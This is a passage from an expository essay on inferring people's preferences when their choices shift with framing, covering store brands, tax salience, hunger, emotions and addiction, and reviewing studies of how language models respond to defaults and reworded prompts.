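Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that everyone would be better off evaluating brands as an informed expert does. They use one group's choices to infer what another group prefers, as Goldin and Reck do when they match followers of a default to consistent choosers. They adjust for income and other traits, and compare households that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter. Pharmacists and physicians still chose store brands 15 percentage points more often than other households. If their assumption about experts is right, more than half of the average household's purchases of national-brand headache remedies are mistakes.

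Health workers were no more likely than anyone else to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, which suggests that pharmacists are not simply thriftier than other people. Occupation also made little difference to the choice of headache remedy among shoppers who could name the active ingredients of the main brands and believed that store brands were just as safe, so knowledge seems to explain most of the gap. Chefs chose store brands for 77 per cent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 per cent for the average household. But they also bought more store-brand headache remedies. They may apply what they know about one kind of product to another, or they may care less about brands in general.

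The assumption could also fail because experts' knowledge may change how well the product works for them. If believing in Bayer makes its tablets relieve pain better, a shopper who believes in the brand gets more relief for the extra $4.30, while a pharmacist would not. Both could be choosing correctly, and learning the facts could make the shopper worse off. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

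### Two conditions for a mistake

Bernheim argues that choosing differently under two frames does not prove that either choice was wrong. People may have no ready-made ranking of the options, and may weigh them differently each time they choose. Under Bernheim and Rangel's definition, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would choose differently in a setting where they understood them.

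Neither condition refers to the person's true preferences. If one did, the argument would be circular, because the analyst would identify mistakes by comparing choices with preferences and infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

In Bernheim's example, someone chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. They take the yellow box because they wrongly remember that it contains bananas. If they would have taken the apples after looking inside both boxes, their choice was a mistake. Regret alone would not show this, because a person who says they would have been happier with apples may just have changed their mind. But if they say they thought the yellow box contained bananas, we learn that they misunderstood their options.

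Bernheim thinks Chetty and colleagues have not met the first condition. When they surveyed 91 of the supermarket's customers, the typical customer knew the tax status of seven out of eight products, and most knew the tax rate. Perhaps the new tags put shoppers off by reminding them that part of their money would go to the government. If so, choices made under the new tags would not clearly be a better guide to what shoppers want. Chetty and colleagues would have to show that shoppers don't think of the tax when they see an ordinary tag.

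There is some evidence that people overlook the sales tax. Most of the undergraduates left it out even when asked about the bill at the till, although they were looking at a photograph and not shopping. The results for beer also count against Bernheim's alternative. The shelf price of beer includes the excise tax without drawing attention to it, so a dislike of paying the government would not explain why people respond so much more to that tax than to the sales tax.

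Some shoppers also had false beliefs, which meet the first condition more clearly. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a short reply with the same title as the original study, points out that 20 per cent of the surveyed customers thought toothpaste was untaxed. If the same share were wrong about the tagged products, correcting their beliefs would account for 20 of the 65 percentage points of the tax that shoppers had been ignoring, or 31 per cent of the fall in sales. The rest would come from people who knew about the tax but did not think of it.

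The conditions are harder to apply to someone who ignores the tax on purpose. Take a shopper who spends $1,000 on a good with a 10 per cent tax, and who would buy 1 per cent less for every 1 per cent rise in price. By ignoring the tax, they buy about $100 too much. These extra purchases are worth up to 10 per cent less than they cost, and 5 per cent less on average, so the shopper loses about $5. Working out the tax every time might well be more trouble than saving $5 is worth. This shopper understands the tax, but their choices when tags include it still show what they would buy if the calculation took no effort.

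### Testing people's understanding

An analyst can gather evidence for the first condition by testing whether people understand what they are choosing. Bernheim describes two investments that are worth the same. The first is $10 that earns 6 per cent interest a day, compounded for 15 days, and the second pays $24 after 15 days. If someone would pay $15 for the second but only $11 for the first, and also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to trust the $15 valuation. The $4 gap is the most this person can lose by misjudging the first investment.

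In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) use this idea to judge financial education. They compared two courses, only one of which included practice and feedback. Only that course reduced the average size of people's errors, although both looked equally good by the usual standards, which are scores on a test of financial knowledge and whether people's choices move in the expected direction.

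Choices can move in the right direction without getting better. Suppose two people would each pay $20 for an investment described simply. When the description involves compound interest, one offers $16 and the other $20. A course then persuades both that compound interest is powerful, and each offers $4 more. The average offer has risen, but the average error is still $2, because the first person now offers the correct $20 and the second offers $24, which is $4 too much.

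This is also a reason to be careful about using knowledge tests to choose a trusted frame. Someone can pass a test on compound interest and still misjudge an investment, so the analyst also has to check how that person makes decisions.

### When neither frame is better

A price tag that includes sales tax gives shoppers a fact that the ordinary tag leaves out. Defaults usually don't differ in the information they give. A worker can understand a pension plan whether they have to opt in or opt out, so neither default is an obvious choice for the trusted frame. No ordering of a list is an obvious choice either, since some option always has to come first.

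Bernheim suggests looking for another setting that avoids the problem. For lists, an experimenter could offer the options in pairs, or arrange them on a screen so that no position has an advantage. For pensions, the setting might be a meeting with an adviser who explains the consequences of each savings rate but recommends none. Suppose a worker who knows little about finance saves nothing if left alone, but saves 10 per cent of salary after seeing advertisements that show happy pensioners on cruise ships. After meeting the adviser, the worker chooses 8 per cent, and would choose 10 per cent over nothing if those were the only options. The analyst can then conclude that the advertisements improve the worker's choice, without relying on what the worker chose before the meeting.

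Like the counselling that Goldin and Reck suggested, the adviser might change what the worker wants, if only by choosing which facts to explain and in what order. A worker might also understand everything the adviser explains and still save 3 per cent under one default and 6 per cent under another. Under Bernheim's conditions, neither choice is a mistake, so the analyst has to keep both, and P\* does not rank the two rates.

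## Choices made hungry, angry or afraid

Hunger changes how good a meal is, whereas a default or an anchor doesn't change how good a pension or a keyboard is. Hunger can also change what someone orders for a meal they will eat next week, when they may not be hungry. To infer preferences from such choices, an analyst has to separate these two effects.

### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, did this with 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They offered each employee a free snack of their choice, to be delivered a week later. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar.

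The researchers approached half of the employees just after lunch and the other half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some employees expected their snack after lunch and others late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back at the promised time, asked everyone again which snack they wanted, without mentioning the earlier choice, and gave them that one.

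| When choosing | When eating | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

Whether employees were hungry or sated when they first chose, those choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those choosing for after lunch. The figures were 78 and 42 per cent among hungry employees, and 56 and 26 per cent among sated ones. These differences need not be mistakes, because a chocolate bar may well be worth more to someone who is hungry.

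Present hunger also had an effect. For a snack to be eaten late in the afternoon, 78 per cent of hungry employees chose an unhealthy one, compared with 56 per cent of sated employees. For a snack to be eaten after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. Each comparison was between employees choosing for the same time of day, so their hunger when choosing could not have affected how much they would enjoy the snack. However, the researchers did not measure hunger, and people may also be more tired or bored late in the afternoon.

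### The same hunger as outcome and frame

Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the outcome because it remains when a planner takes over the decision. But if a planner picks an employee's snack a week ahead, the employee's hunger on the day of eating still affects how good the snack will be, while their hunger on the day of choosing no longer matters. By this test, hunger when eating is part of the outcome and hunger when choosing is a frame. If someone chooses a snack and eats it at once, the two coincide, and we can't tell from the choice how much each affected it.

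Each employee made the advance choice in only one state, hungry or not, so Goldin and Reck's method for pension records applies here too. Suppose hunger never makes anyone switch from an unhealthy snack to fruit. For a snack to be eaten on a hungry afternoon, 56 per cent would then choose an unhealthy one in either state, 22 per cent would choose fruit in either state, and 22 per cent would choose an unhealthy one only if they were hungry when choosing. Among the consistent choosers, 72 per cent (56/78) prefer the unhealthy snack. For a snack to be eaten after lunch, 31 per cent (26/84) do.

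The choices on the day cast doubt on these estimates. About 70 of the 99 employees who had chosen fruit in advance switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Many people who would have chosen fruit a week ahead in either state must therefore have wanted something else when the snack arrived.

Trouble imagining future hunger cannot explain this. Employees who chose a snack late one afternoon to eat late on another were presumably about as hungry both times, but the share choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 78 per cent in the advance choice to 92 per cent in the immediate one. Among those who chose after lunch both times, it rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the change to present bias and compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is, but they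 expect to have more self-control next week than they are willing to show now.

People's earlier hunger may affect even the choices they make on the day. Two groups had just eaten lunch when the snacks arrived, but 82 per cent of those who had been hungry a week before took an unhealthy snack, compared with 70 per cent of those who had not. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people partly kept to their original plans.

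### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turn the effect of the present state into a model. They argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Let u(c, s) be the value of consuming c in state s. Someone now in state s′ predicts this value to be

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′),

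where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to an employee who is hungry and 2 to the same employee after lunch, while an apple is worth 5 at either time. If α is 0.5, the hungry employee predicts that chocolate after lunch will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so they order it even though they will prefer the apple after lunch. When ordering after lunch for a hungry afternoon, the employee again predicts that chocolate will be worth 6. This is well below its true value of 10 but still above the apple's, so they order the right snack. The bias leads to a wrong choice only when the value of the alternative lies between the predicted value and the true one.

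People who choose for the state they are already in make no error in this model, because s and s′ are the same. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore suggest reading the choices of the hungry-hungry and sated-sated groups as true preferences, which makes those choices a trusted frame. The other two groups' choices fall between these, as the model predicts. If the share choosing unhealthy snacks rose in proportion to the snacks' value, α would be about 0.31 for hungry employees (16/52) and 0.42 for sated ones (22/52). These figures are only a rough guide, because shares of people are not utilities.

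The model does not explain why the share of the sated-sated group choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 per cent in advance to 70 per cent on the day. An analyst who trusts advance choices would conclude that about a quarter of employees prefer an unhealthy snack after lunch, while one who trusts choices on the day would conclude that more than two-thirds do. Correcting for projection bias does not resolve this disagreement.

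Projection bias could also distort records of ordinary purchases. A tent that will last 100 days and give its owner an average of $1 of enjoyment a day is worth $100. On a day when camping seems worth $1.50, a shopper with an α of 0.4 predicts an average of 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $1.50 = $1.20 a day, and would pay up to $120. On a day when camping seems worth 50 cents, the same shopper would pay no more than $80. A shopper with a single chance to buy may err in either direction. But one who visits often and can't return the tent needs only one enthusiastic day to buy it, so sales would tend to overstate what tents are worth to people.

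### Happiness, anger and fear

Emotions could distort choices about risk in a similar way. *Emotions and Risk Attitudes* (Meier, 2021) used data from 34,176 people interviewed repeatedly for a German survey between 2008 and 2016. Participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and reported how often they had felt happy, sad, angry and afraid in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "very rarely" to "very often". Meier compared each person's answers across years, so lasting differences between people could not produce the results.

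Willingness to take risks, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rose by 0.90 points with each step up in happiness (a combined measure of feeling happy more often and sad less often). It rose by 0.25 points with each step up in anger and fell by 0.51 with each step up in fear. An analyst who recorded only whether people were in a bad mood would therefore combine anger and fear, two frames with opposite effects, and frame monotonicity would fail.

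The sample is large enough to make these estimates precise, but the effects are small. People become less willing to take risks as they get older, and one step in happiness makes about as much difference to that willingness as five years of age. An individual's answers typically varied by about 14 points around their own average, so a change of less than one point accounts for very little of that variation.

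Other things in a person's life could also change both their emotions and their attitude to risk. Meier therefore looked at 1,118 people who had lost a parent or child, excluding anyone who inherited money. Their willingness to take risks was 1.40 points lower in the first survey after the death than in later surveys. It had not been falling before the death, and Meier found no matching change in income, employment or worries about money. Dividing the fall by the accompanying drop in positive emotions gives an effect several times larger than the one in the main comparison. Meier does not claim this proves causation, since bereavement can change a person's outlook in many ways.

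Experimenters can assign moods at random, but making them strong is harder. Treffers, Koellinger and Picot (*In the Mood for Risk?*) showed most of their 253 participants a seven-minute film clip that was joyful, frightening or sad, while a control group watched nothing. Participants then made a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Some received €9 whatever they chose, and others could win up to €15.40 on top of an attendance fee. A third group had a 1 in 36 chance of having their winnings multiplied by 100, to as much as €1,540.

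Across all stakes, sad participants were more cautious than the control group. Treffers and colleagues found no effect of any mood when the stakes were high, and concluded that any such effect is probably small or non-existent. But they had usable answers from only 69 people in the high-stakes group, and calculated that they had only an even chance of detecting an effect that explained about a tenth of the variation in choices. The estimated effect of sadness was almost the same at high stakes (0.19) as at low stakes (0.20), and neither was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that large sums stop moods from affecting people's choices.

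### Risk attitudes during the pandemic

*Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) looked for day-to-day changes in people's preferences. It used 2,266 sets of answers collected in the Netherlands on days in March and December 2020, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment in 20 scenarios with different interest rates, delays and chances of receiving the later payment. Goossens and Knoef used these choices to estimate each person's risk aversion, present bias and patience.

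People who answered when hospital admissions were rising faster were more risk-averse, more patient and less present-biased. When the daily change in admissions was 73 percentage points higher, the median measure of risk aversion was 1.77 instead of 1.69, and the median annual discount rate was 0.8 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent. Averages for March and December were almost identical, so comparing only those two months would have suggested that preferences were stable.

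These results are weaker evidence of changing preferences than they may seem. Although the survey ran daily, different people answered on different days, and nobody answered more than twice. When Goossens and Knoef estimated changes within the same person, the effect on risk aversion was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no relationship with admissions. The estimates also rely on only about 50 days of news. Everyone who answered on a given day shared the same news, and the margins of error do not account for this.

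Goossens and Knoef suggest that fear caused the greater risk aversion, but they had only yearly measurements of fear. People may also have learned something about the future from the news. Someone who saves more because a recession now looks likely has new information about the options, and may have the same preferences as before. Goossens and Knoef found that admissions had no clear effect on how long participants expected to live, but their expectations about jobs or prices could have changed.

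When fear does influence a choice, it can be either a frame or part of the outcome. It is a frame if it makes an investor turn down shares they would hold for 20 years, because the fear will have passed by the time they spend the money. But if owning the shares would keep the investor awake every night, the fear is part of the outcome, and a planner buying shares for them would have to take it into account.

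### Separating traits, states and errors

A person's answers to the same question can differ because their state has changed or because they answer carelessly. Repeated measurements can help an analyst to separate both of these from the person's lasting trait. In a simple model,

answer = trait + state + error,

where the trait stays the same, the state changes over days or weeks, and the error is different every time.

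Suppose many people answer the same question twice, far enough apart for their first state to have passed. If trait, state and error are unrelated to one another, only the trait can make the two answers alike, so their correlation is the trait's share of the total variation. In Meier's data, answers about risk had a correlation of 0.58 after one year and 0.54 after three. By this reasoning, a little over half of the variation came from lasting differences between people. The rest was a mixture of states and errors, which yearly surveys cannot separate.

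To divide the remaining 45 per cent between states and errors, an analyst could ask people the same question twice on the same day, before their state changes. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.75, trait and state together would account for 75 per cent of the variation. With 55 per cent from the trait, states would account for 20 per cent and errors for 25 per cent. The calculation would overstate the effect of states if people remembered and repeated their first answer.

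Researchers can also measure people while a known cause changes their state. In *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020) recruited 64 American football fans to watch one of two games in a New York sports bar. About 15 times each, during breaks, fans reported how happy they were and made decisions about real money. To isolate changes in happiness, the researchers used changes in a team's chance of winning, which a fan's careless answers could not have affected. Happier fans gave more to charity and trusted a stranger with more money. Happiness had no statistically significant effect on what they would pay for a gamble or a consumer good.

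With enough measurements, an analyst could predict what each fan would give after a touchdown and after a fumble, but would still not know which amount the fan really wanted to give. Averaging the two amounts would not settle this, because the average depends on when the researchers ask. If someone always orders fruit after lunch and chocolate when hungry, researchers who ask only after lunch would find a lasting taste for fruit, while those who ask equally often at both times would find no preference.

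### The calm state and the heated one

One argument for trusting calm choices is that the consequences of a decision often outlast the state in which a person makes it. Someone who resigns in anger may be looking for work long after the anger has gone. Read and van Leeuwen also point out that most people spend relatively little time in a heated state, and that while in one they may be too absorbed in immediate needs to care much about the future.

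The argument for trusting heated choices is that calm people may not know what they are choosing. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. People can also overestimate how bad an experience will be. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. It would be hard to justify overruling the patients just because the others judged more calmly.

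In the snack experiment, sated employees misjudged their future hunger about as badly as hungry employees misjudged being full, so neither state has a clear advantage. Read and van Leeuwen hold that the relevant preferences are those a person will have when the consequences arrive. On this view, the best guide is a choice made in the same state, hungry or sated, in which the person will eat the snack.

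This rule works less well when the consequences arrive in several states. Resigning may bring an hour of satisfaction while the person is angry and months of regret once they are calm. To learn whether the satisfaction was worth the regret, an analyst needs a choice in which the person weighs the two, but the person can make that choice only while angry or while calm. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. His order shows what he wanted before he heard the song, but it does not show that this preference was better.

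P\* would rank two options only if the person makes the same choice between them in both states. To rank the other pairs, an analyst needs evidence that one state interferes with the person's understanding of the options.

### Cues and addiction

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that such evidence exists for addiction. Their model starts from the premises that addicts often use a drug by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger this mistaken use, and that they understand the problem and try to manage it. A cue might be a bar where a former smoker used to light up. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience that one system in the brain learns which cues predict a reward, and that repeated use of an addictive substance makes this system malfunction when those cues are present.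 They conclude that an analyst should drop choices made in the presence of these cues and rely on others, such as commitments a person makes in advance.

*From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) describes the use of addictive substances as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. The two are hard to tell apart because a cue may also produce a real craving. Like hunger, a craving remains even if a planner makes the decision, and it can make the drug worth more to the person.

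Suppose a cigarette is worth 2 to a smoker without a craving and 5 during one. The cue makes the smoker expect a value of 9. When calm, the smoker has projection bias with α = 0.5, and so predicts that a cigarette during a craving will be worth only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. Whether smoking during a craving is a mistake depends on the cigarette's price and its harm to health, measured in the same units.

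| Cost of the cigarette | Choice made calmly in advance | Choice made after the cue | Better for the smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| 3.5 to 5 | Refuse | Smoke | Smoke |
| 5 to 9 | Refuse | Smoke | Refuse |
| Above 9 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

By varying the price, an analyst could find the 3.5 and the 9, the costs at which the smoker's choice changes in each state, but not the 5, because the smoker never acts on it. Dropping the choices made after the cue gives the right answer when the cost is above 5 but the wrong one when it is between 3.5 and 5. Projection bias may well affect real addicts in this way, since Loewenstein and colleagues list heroin craving among the states for which researchers have found evidence consistent with the bias.

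The third premise, that addicts try to manage their own susceptibility, seems to favour the calm choice, because someone who avoids the bar is trying not to smoke. But the decision to avoid the bar is also made away from the cue, so it may rest on the same underestimate of the craving.

Other models of cues don't assume that the person forecasts badly. In *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a cue gives more weight to a "hot" self whose preferences may conflict with those of a "cold" one. One example is a picture of a starving child that prompts someone to donate. Many people would say that the picture helped the donor see what mattered, but in this model it works the same way as a cue to smoke.

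For smoking, the case for dropping the cued choice is strongest if the cue makes people expect more from a cigarette than they get. An analyst could check this by asking smokers during a craving how much relief they expect, then asking after they smoke how much they got.

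## Language models given different defaults and wordings

People remember their earlier choices, so one person's choices under two frames can influence each other, as they did when Ariely and colleagues gave people several anchors in a row. A language model can start each question with no memory of the last, so an experimenter can give it the same choice under every frame, as many times as they like.

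Goldin and Reck had to infer from pension records how many workers were consistent choosers. With language models, an experimenter can simply count them.

### Baskets of hidden prizes

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapts a game that earlier researchers used with people. The player sees what each kind of prize is worth, but not how many of each kind each basket contains. The player loses 2 points for each number they uncover, then picks a basket and receives the value of its prizes. In half the games, the player can accept a default basket at the start.

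The study tested four models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and o3-Mini), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku) and two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Newer models have since surpassed all of them. People picked the default basket 88 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the same basket when the game offered no default. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33 to 99 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini started close to the human rate and rose to 100 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended near the human rate, at about 90 per cent.

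Accepting every default was a good strategy in this game because the default was always the basket with the most prizes, which was often a valuable one. People averaged 175 points when they could accept a default, and the models that always accepted averaged about 180.

Another version of the game gives better evidence of a bias. It recommended a randomly chosen basket and uncovered that basket's highest number. When this suggestion came at the start, people took it 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion, about as many as people did, but no more than 159 with one.

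*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) extended the study to 14 models and found that some later ones (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models) took the default about as often as people did. The default changed people's choices too, so it may still have a large effect on these models. GPT-5 took the default 99 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning. Medium reasoning, which cost roughly 100 times as much to run, reduced that to below the human rate.

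### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described a vote between options A and B in two ways:

- Every living person must choose. Anyone who chooses A survives. Anyone who chooses B dies if less than half of people choose B.
- If more than half of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than half choose B, everyone survives.

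Both prompts asked which option the model would choose if it were a living person. Wang and Zhang gave each of 82 models from 11 families each prompt 20 times, for a total of 3,280 responses. The models chose B 4.3 per cent of the time under the first wording and 68.8 per cent under the second. These figures rise to 4.5 and 76.5 per cent when refusals and unclear answers are excluded.

In the disease problem, nobody could tell which students would have switched, but here the results sometimes show which models did. The three Mistral models answered A 59 times and gave one unusable answer under the first wording, then answered B all 60 times under the second, so all three must have switched. The DeepSeek models chose B 25 per cent of the time under one wording and 35 per cent under the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

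The two sets of rules are equivalent except in an exact tie, which the second does not cover. But the wording may change what a model expects other voters to do. The first prompt states that A is safe, while the second draws attention to an outcome in which everyone survives. A model that wants as many people as possible to live, and assumes that everyone has read the same prompt, could sensibly choose A after the first, expecting few others to risk B, and B after the second, without any change in its aims. A model that cared only about its own survival would have no such reason to switch, because A is never the more dangerous choice.

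### Four ways to present a default

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) varied both the default and the sentence that introduced it. It used two four-player games. In the first, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the second, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution if the total is below 60. The defaults were 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30 in the first game and 0, 15 and 30 in the second.

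The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each number, so they did not have to sample answers repeatedly. They measured a default's effect by how much pre-filling a number raised its probability. The table shows averages for seven models. Four are versions of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, and the others are Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

| How the prompt presents the number | Pull when taking tokens | Pull when contributing |
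|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the model can change it | 53 points | 41 points |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| Shown by default, but the model should select whatever it prefers | 42 points | 15 points |
| Suggested by the system, but the model should choose its preferred number | 70 points | 32 points |

The third sentence, which most explicitly allows the model to ignore the default, had the weakest pull in both games. The fourth, which the researchers call instructive, had a stronger pull than the first in one game and a weaker one in the other.

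When the default was 18 tokens, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of 99 per cent under the first sentence and practically zero under the third. Gemma 4 often followed defaults when taking tokens but never when contributing. A model's tendency to follow defaults therefore varies with the wording and the task. Montero-Porras and colleagues also conclude that wording matters more than which model is choosing, but their figures support this less well. In the first game, the pull of the default under any one sentence typically varied by about 40 points around its average across models and defaults, while the averages for the four sentences differed by at most 29 points.

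A model trained to do what its prompt asks may treat a pre-filled number as an instruction. That would explain why explicit permission weakens the number's effect, but not why a suggestion from the system had less effect than the neutral sentence in the second game. Montero-Porras and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

If the language model reads the default as an instruction, the default is more than a frame, and keeping it means obeying someone. In Suleymanov's model, that choice would be compliance with the principal and would not reveal the agent's own tastes. An experimenter could test this by telling the language model that the default was drawn at random, much as the Afghan employees knew that a lottery had set theirs.

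### Chance or several rankings?

Language models' outputs are usually sampled partly at random, so a change of answer may be due to chance rather than the frame. If a model chooses A 70 per cent of the time under both wordings, trying each wording once will produce different answers 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An experimenter has to repeat each wording to separate the effect of framing from chance.

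Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave language models pairs of prompts that described the same odds in different words, with questions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. One prompt might give a 60 per cent chance of success, and the other a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". It switched between yes and no in only 0.63 per cent of cases. In a follow-up with three of the models, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for answers to different wordings, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

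When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between the two versions fell to 6.7 per cent, about what chance alone would produce. Such a prompt could be a candidate for a trusted frame because it presents both sides. But a model can give the same bad advice every time, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the advice was good.

Randomness also makes P\* hard to apply, because one stray choice in a thousand trials is enough to leave two options unranked. Small samples can miss such choices. A model that would pick an option 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of never picking it in 20 trials. An analyst could treat rare choices as mistakes, but would have to choose a cutoff for what counts as rare.

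Recording only the choices can also hide a framing effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses to an edited framing problem, but the probability it reported for the risky option was about 11 percentage points lower when the problem described losses.

An analyst might instead rank x above y if the model picks x more than half the time under every frame. Unlike P\*, this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose that, under every frame, a model follows the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b equally often. It then picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time.

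Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found evidence that language models' choices reflect a mixture of several rankings. They asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare jokes, potential victims of a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same, the models were inconsistent in ways that a single ranking with independent random errors could not explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

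These rankings need not represent different values. Most of the models also seemed to have more than one ranking of cities by population, even though that ranking has a correct answer. One model placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors that are related across comparisons.

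### Models that hardly respond to frames

Some models make very stable choices between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. Models built for reasoning made nearly the same choices regardless of the order of the options or whether the problem described gains or losses. Conversational models were more sensitive to gain and loss framing than people were. Comparisons between related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of model.

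More recent models' choices can stay almost the same when the prompt is reworded. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models either a fixed number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The study varied the fixed number to find where each model switched between the two options, then repeated this with 37 rewrites of the prompt that kept the same information. After excluding the most extreme fifth of the results, it found that the switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

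The stable models may simply be multiplying payoffs by probabilities, since a calculation gives the same answer whatever the wording. This would also explain an apparent conflict about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues found it insensitive to framing in gambles with stated payoffs, but Zhang and colleagues found that it changed its advice in about a third of cases. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios did not put a value on the outcomes, so the model had less to calculate.

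A model's preferences may stay the same when a question is reworded but change when they are measured in another way. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one.

An experimenter must also decide which changes to the prompt should make no difference. Mikaelson and colleagues treated as irrelevant an added sentence about a financial adviser reviewing the answer, although it could be a reason for caution. They did not expect choices to stay the same when the tokens went to someone else. Claude Opus 5 would give up the gamble for 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and for 8.0 when playing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not differ between the two cases. If people tend to dislike risk, Claude's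 change could reflect a stable aim of serving the person well.

The setting in which a company deploys a model is also hard to classify. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the setting moved options up or down a model's ranking about three times as far as paraphrasing did. An analyst who counts the setting as a frame would therefore find the model much less consistent than one who counts only paraphrases. But if the model can learn from the setting whom it is helping, the best option may also change.

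### Preference or trained habit

A model that chooses the same option under every frame may still be following a habit it learned in training. Mikaelson and colleagues found that, in realistic scenarios, models' choices were also stable when a bad outcome would trigger a specific disaster, such as a bridge closing, even though the models did not maximise the average payoff. They suggest that stability comes from having one clear rule to apply, whichever rule it is. When the bad outcome was less revenue or fewer trips, rewording had several times as much effect.

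A language model's susceptibility to framing can also be a learned habit. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option under both wordings of a framing problem, and it showed the framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The model may have learned how people are expected to behave in such experiments and acted accordingly.

Observing a model's choices under every possible frame would show exactly how consistent it is, but not whether it has aims. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behaviour fits both a chooser with aims and one that follows a rule without any. Researchers can get further evidence by comparing versions of a model before and after a particular kind of training, as Ge and colleagues did when they linked stable choices to training in mathematics. These comparisons help explain where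 the consistency came from, but choices learned in training could still reflect a preference, since people learn many of their tastes too.

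## Cake or fruit in a cafeteria

A person whose choices change with the framing may have no underlying ranking of the options, although analysts who try to undo a frame's effect usually assume that there is one. In a cafeteria, for example, customers tend to take the food that is displayed most prominently, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat. Suppose a customer, Joe, takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. The cafeteria's director has to put something at the front and wants to do what is best for Joe.

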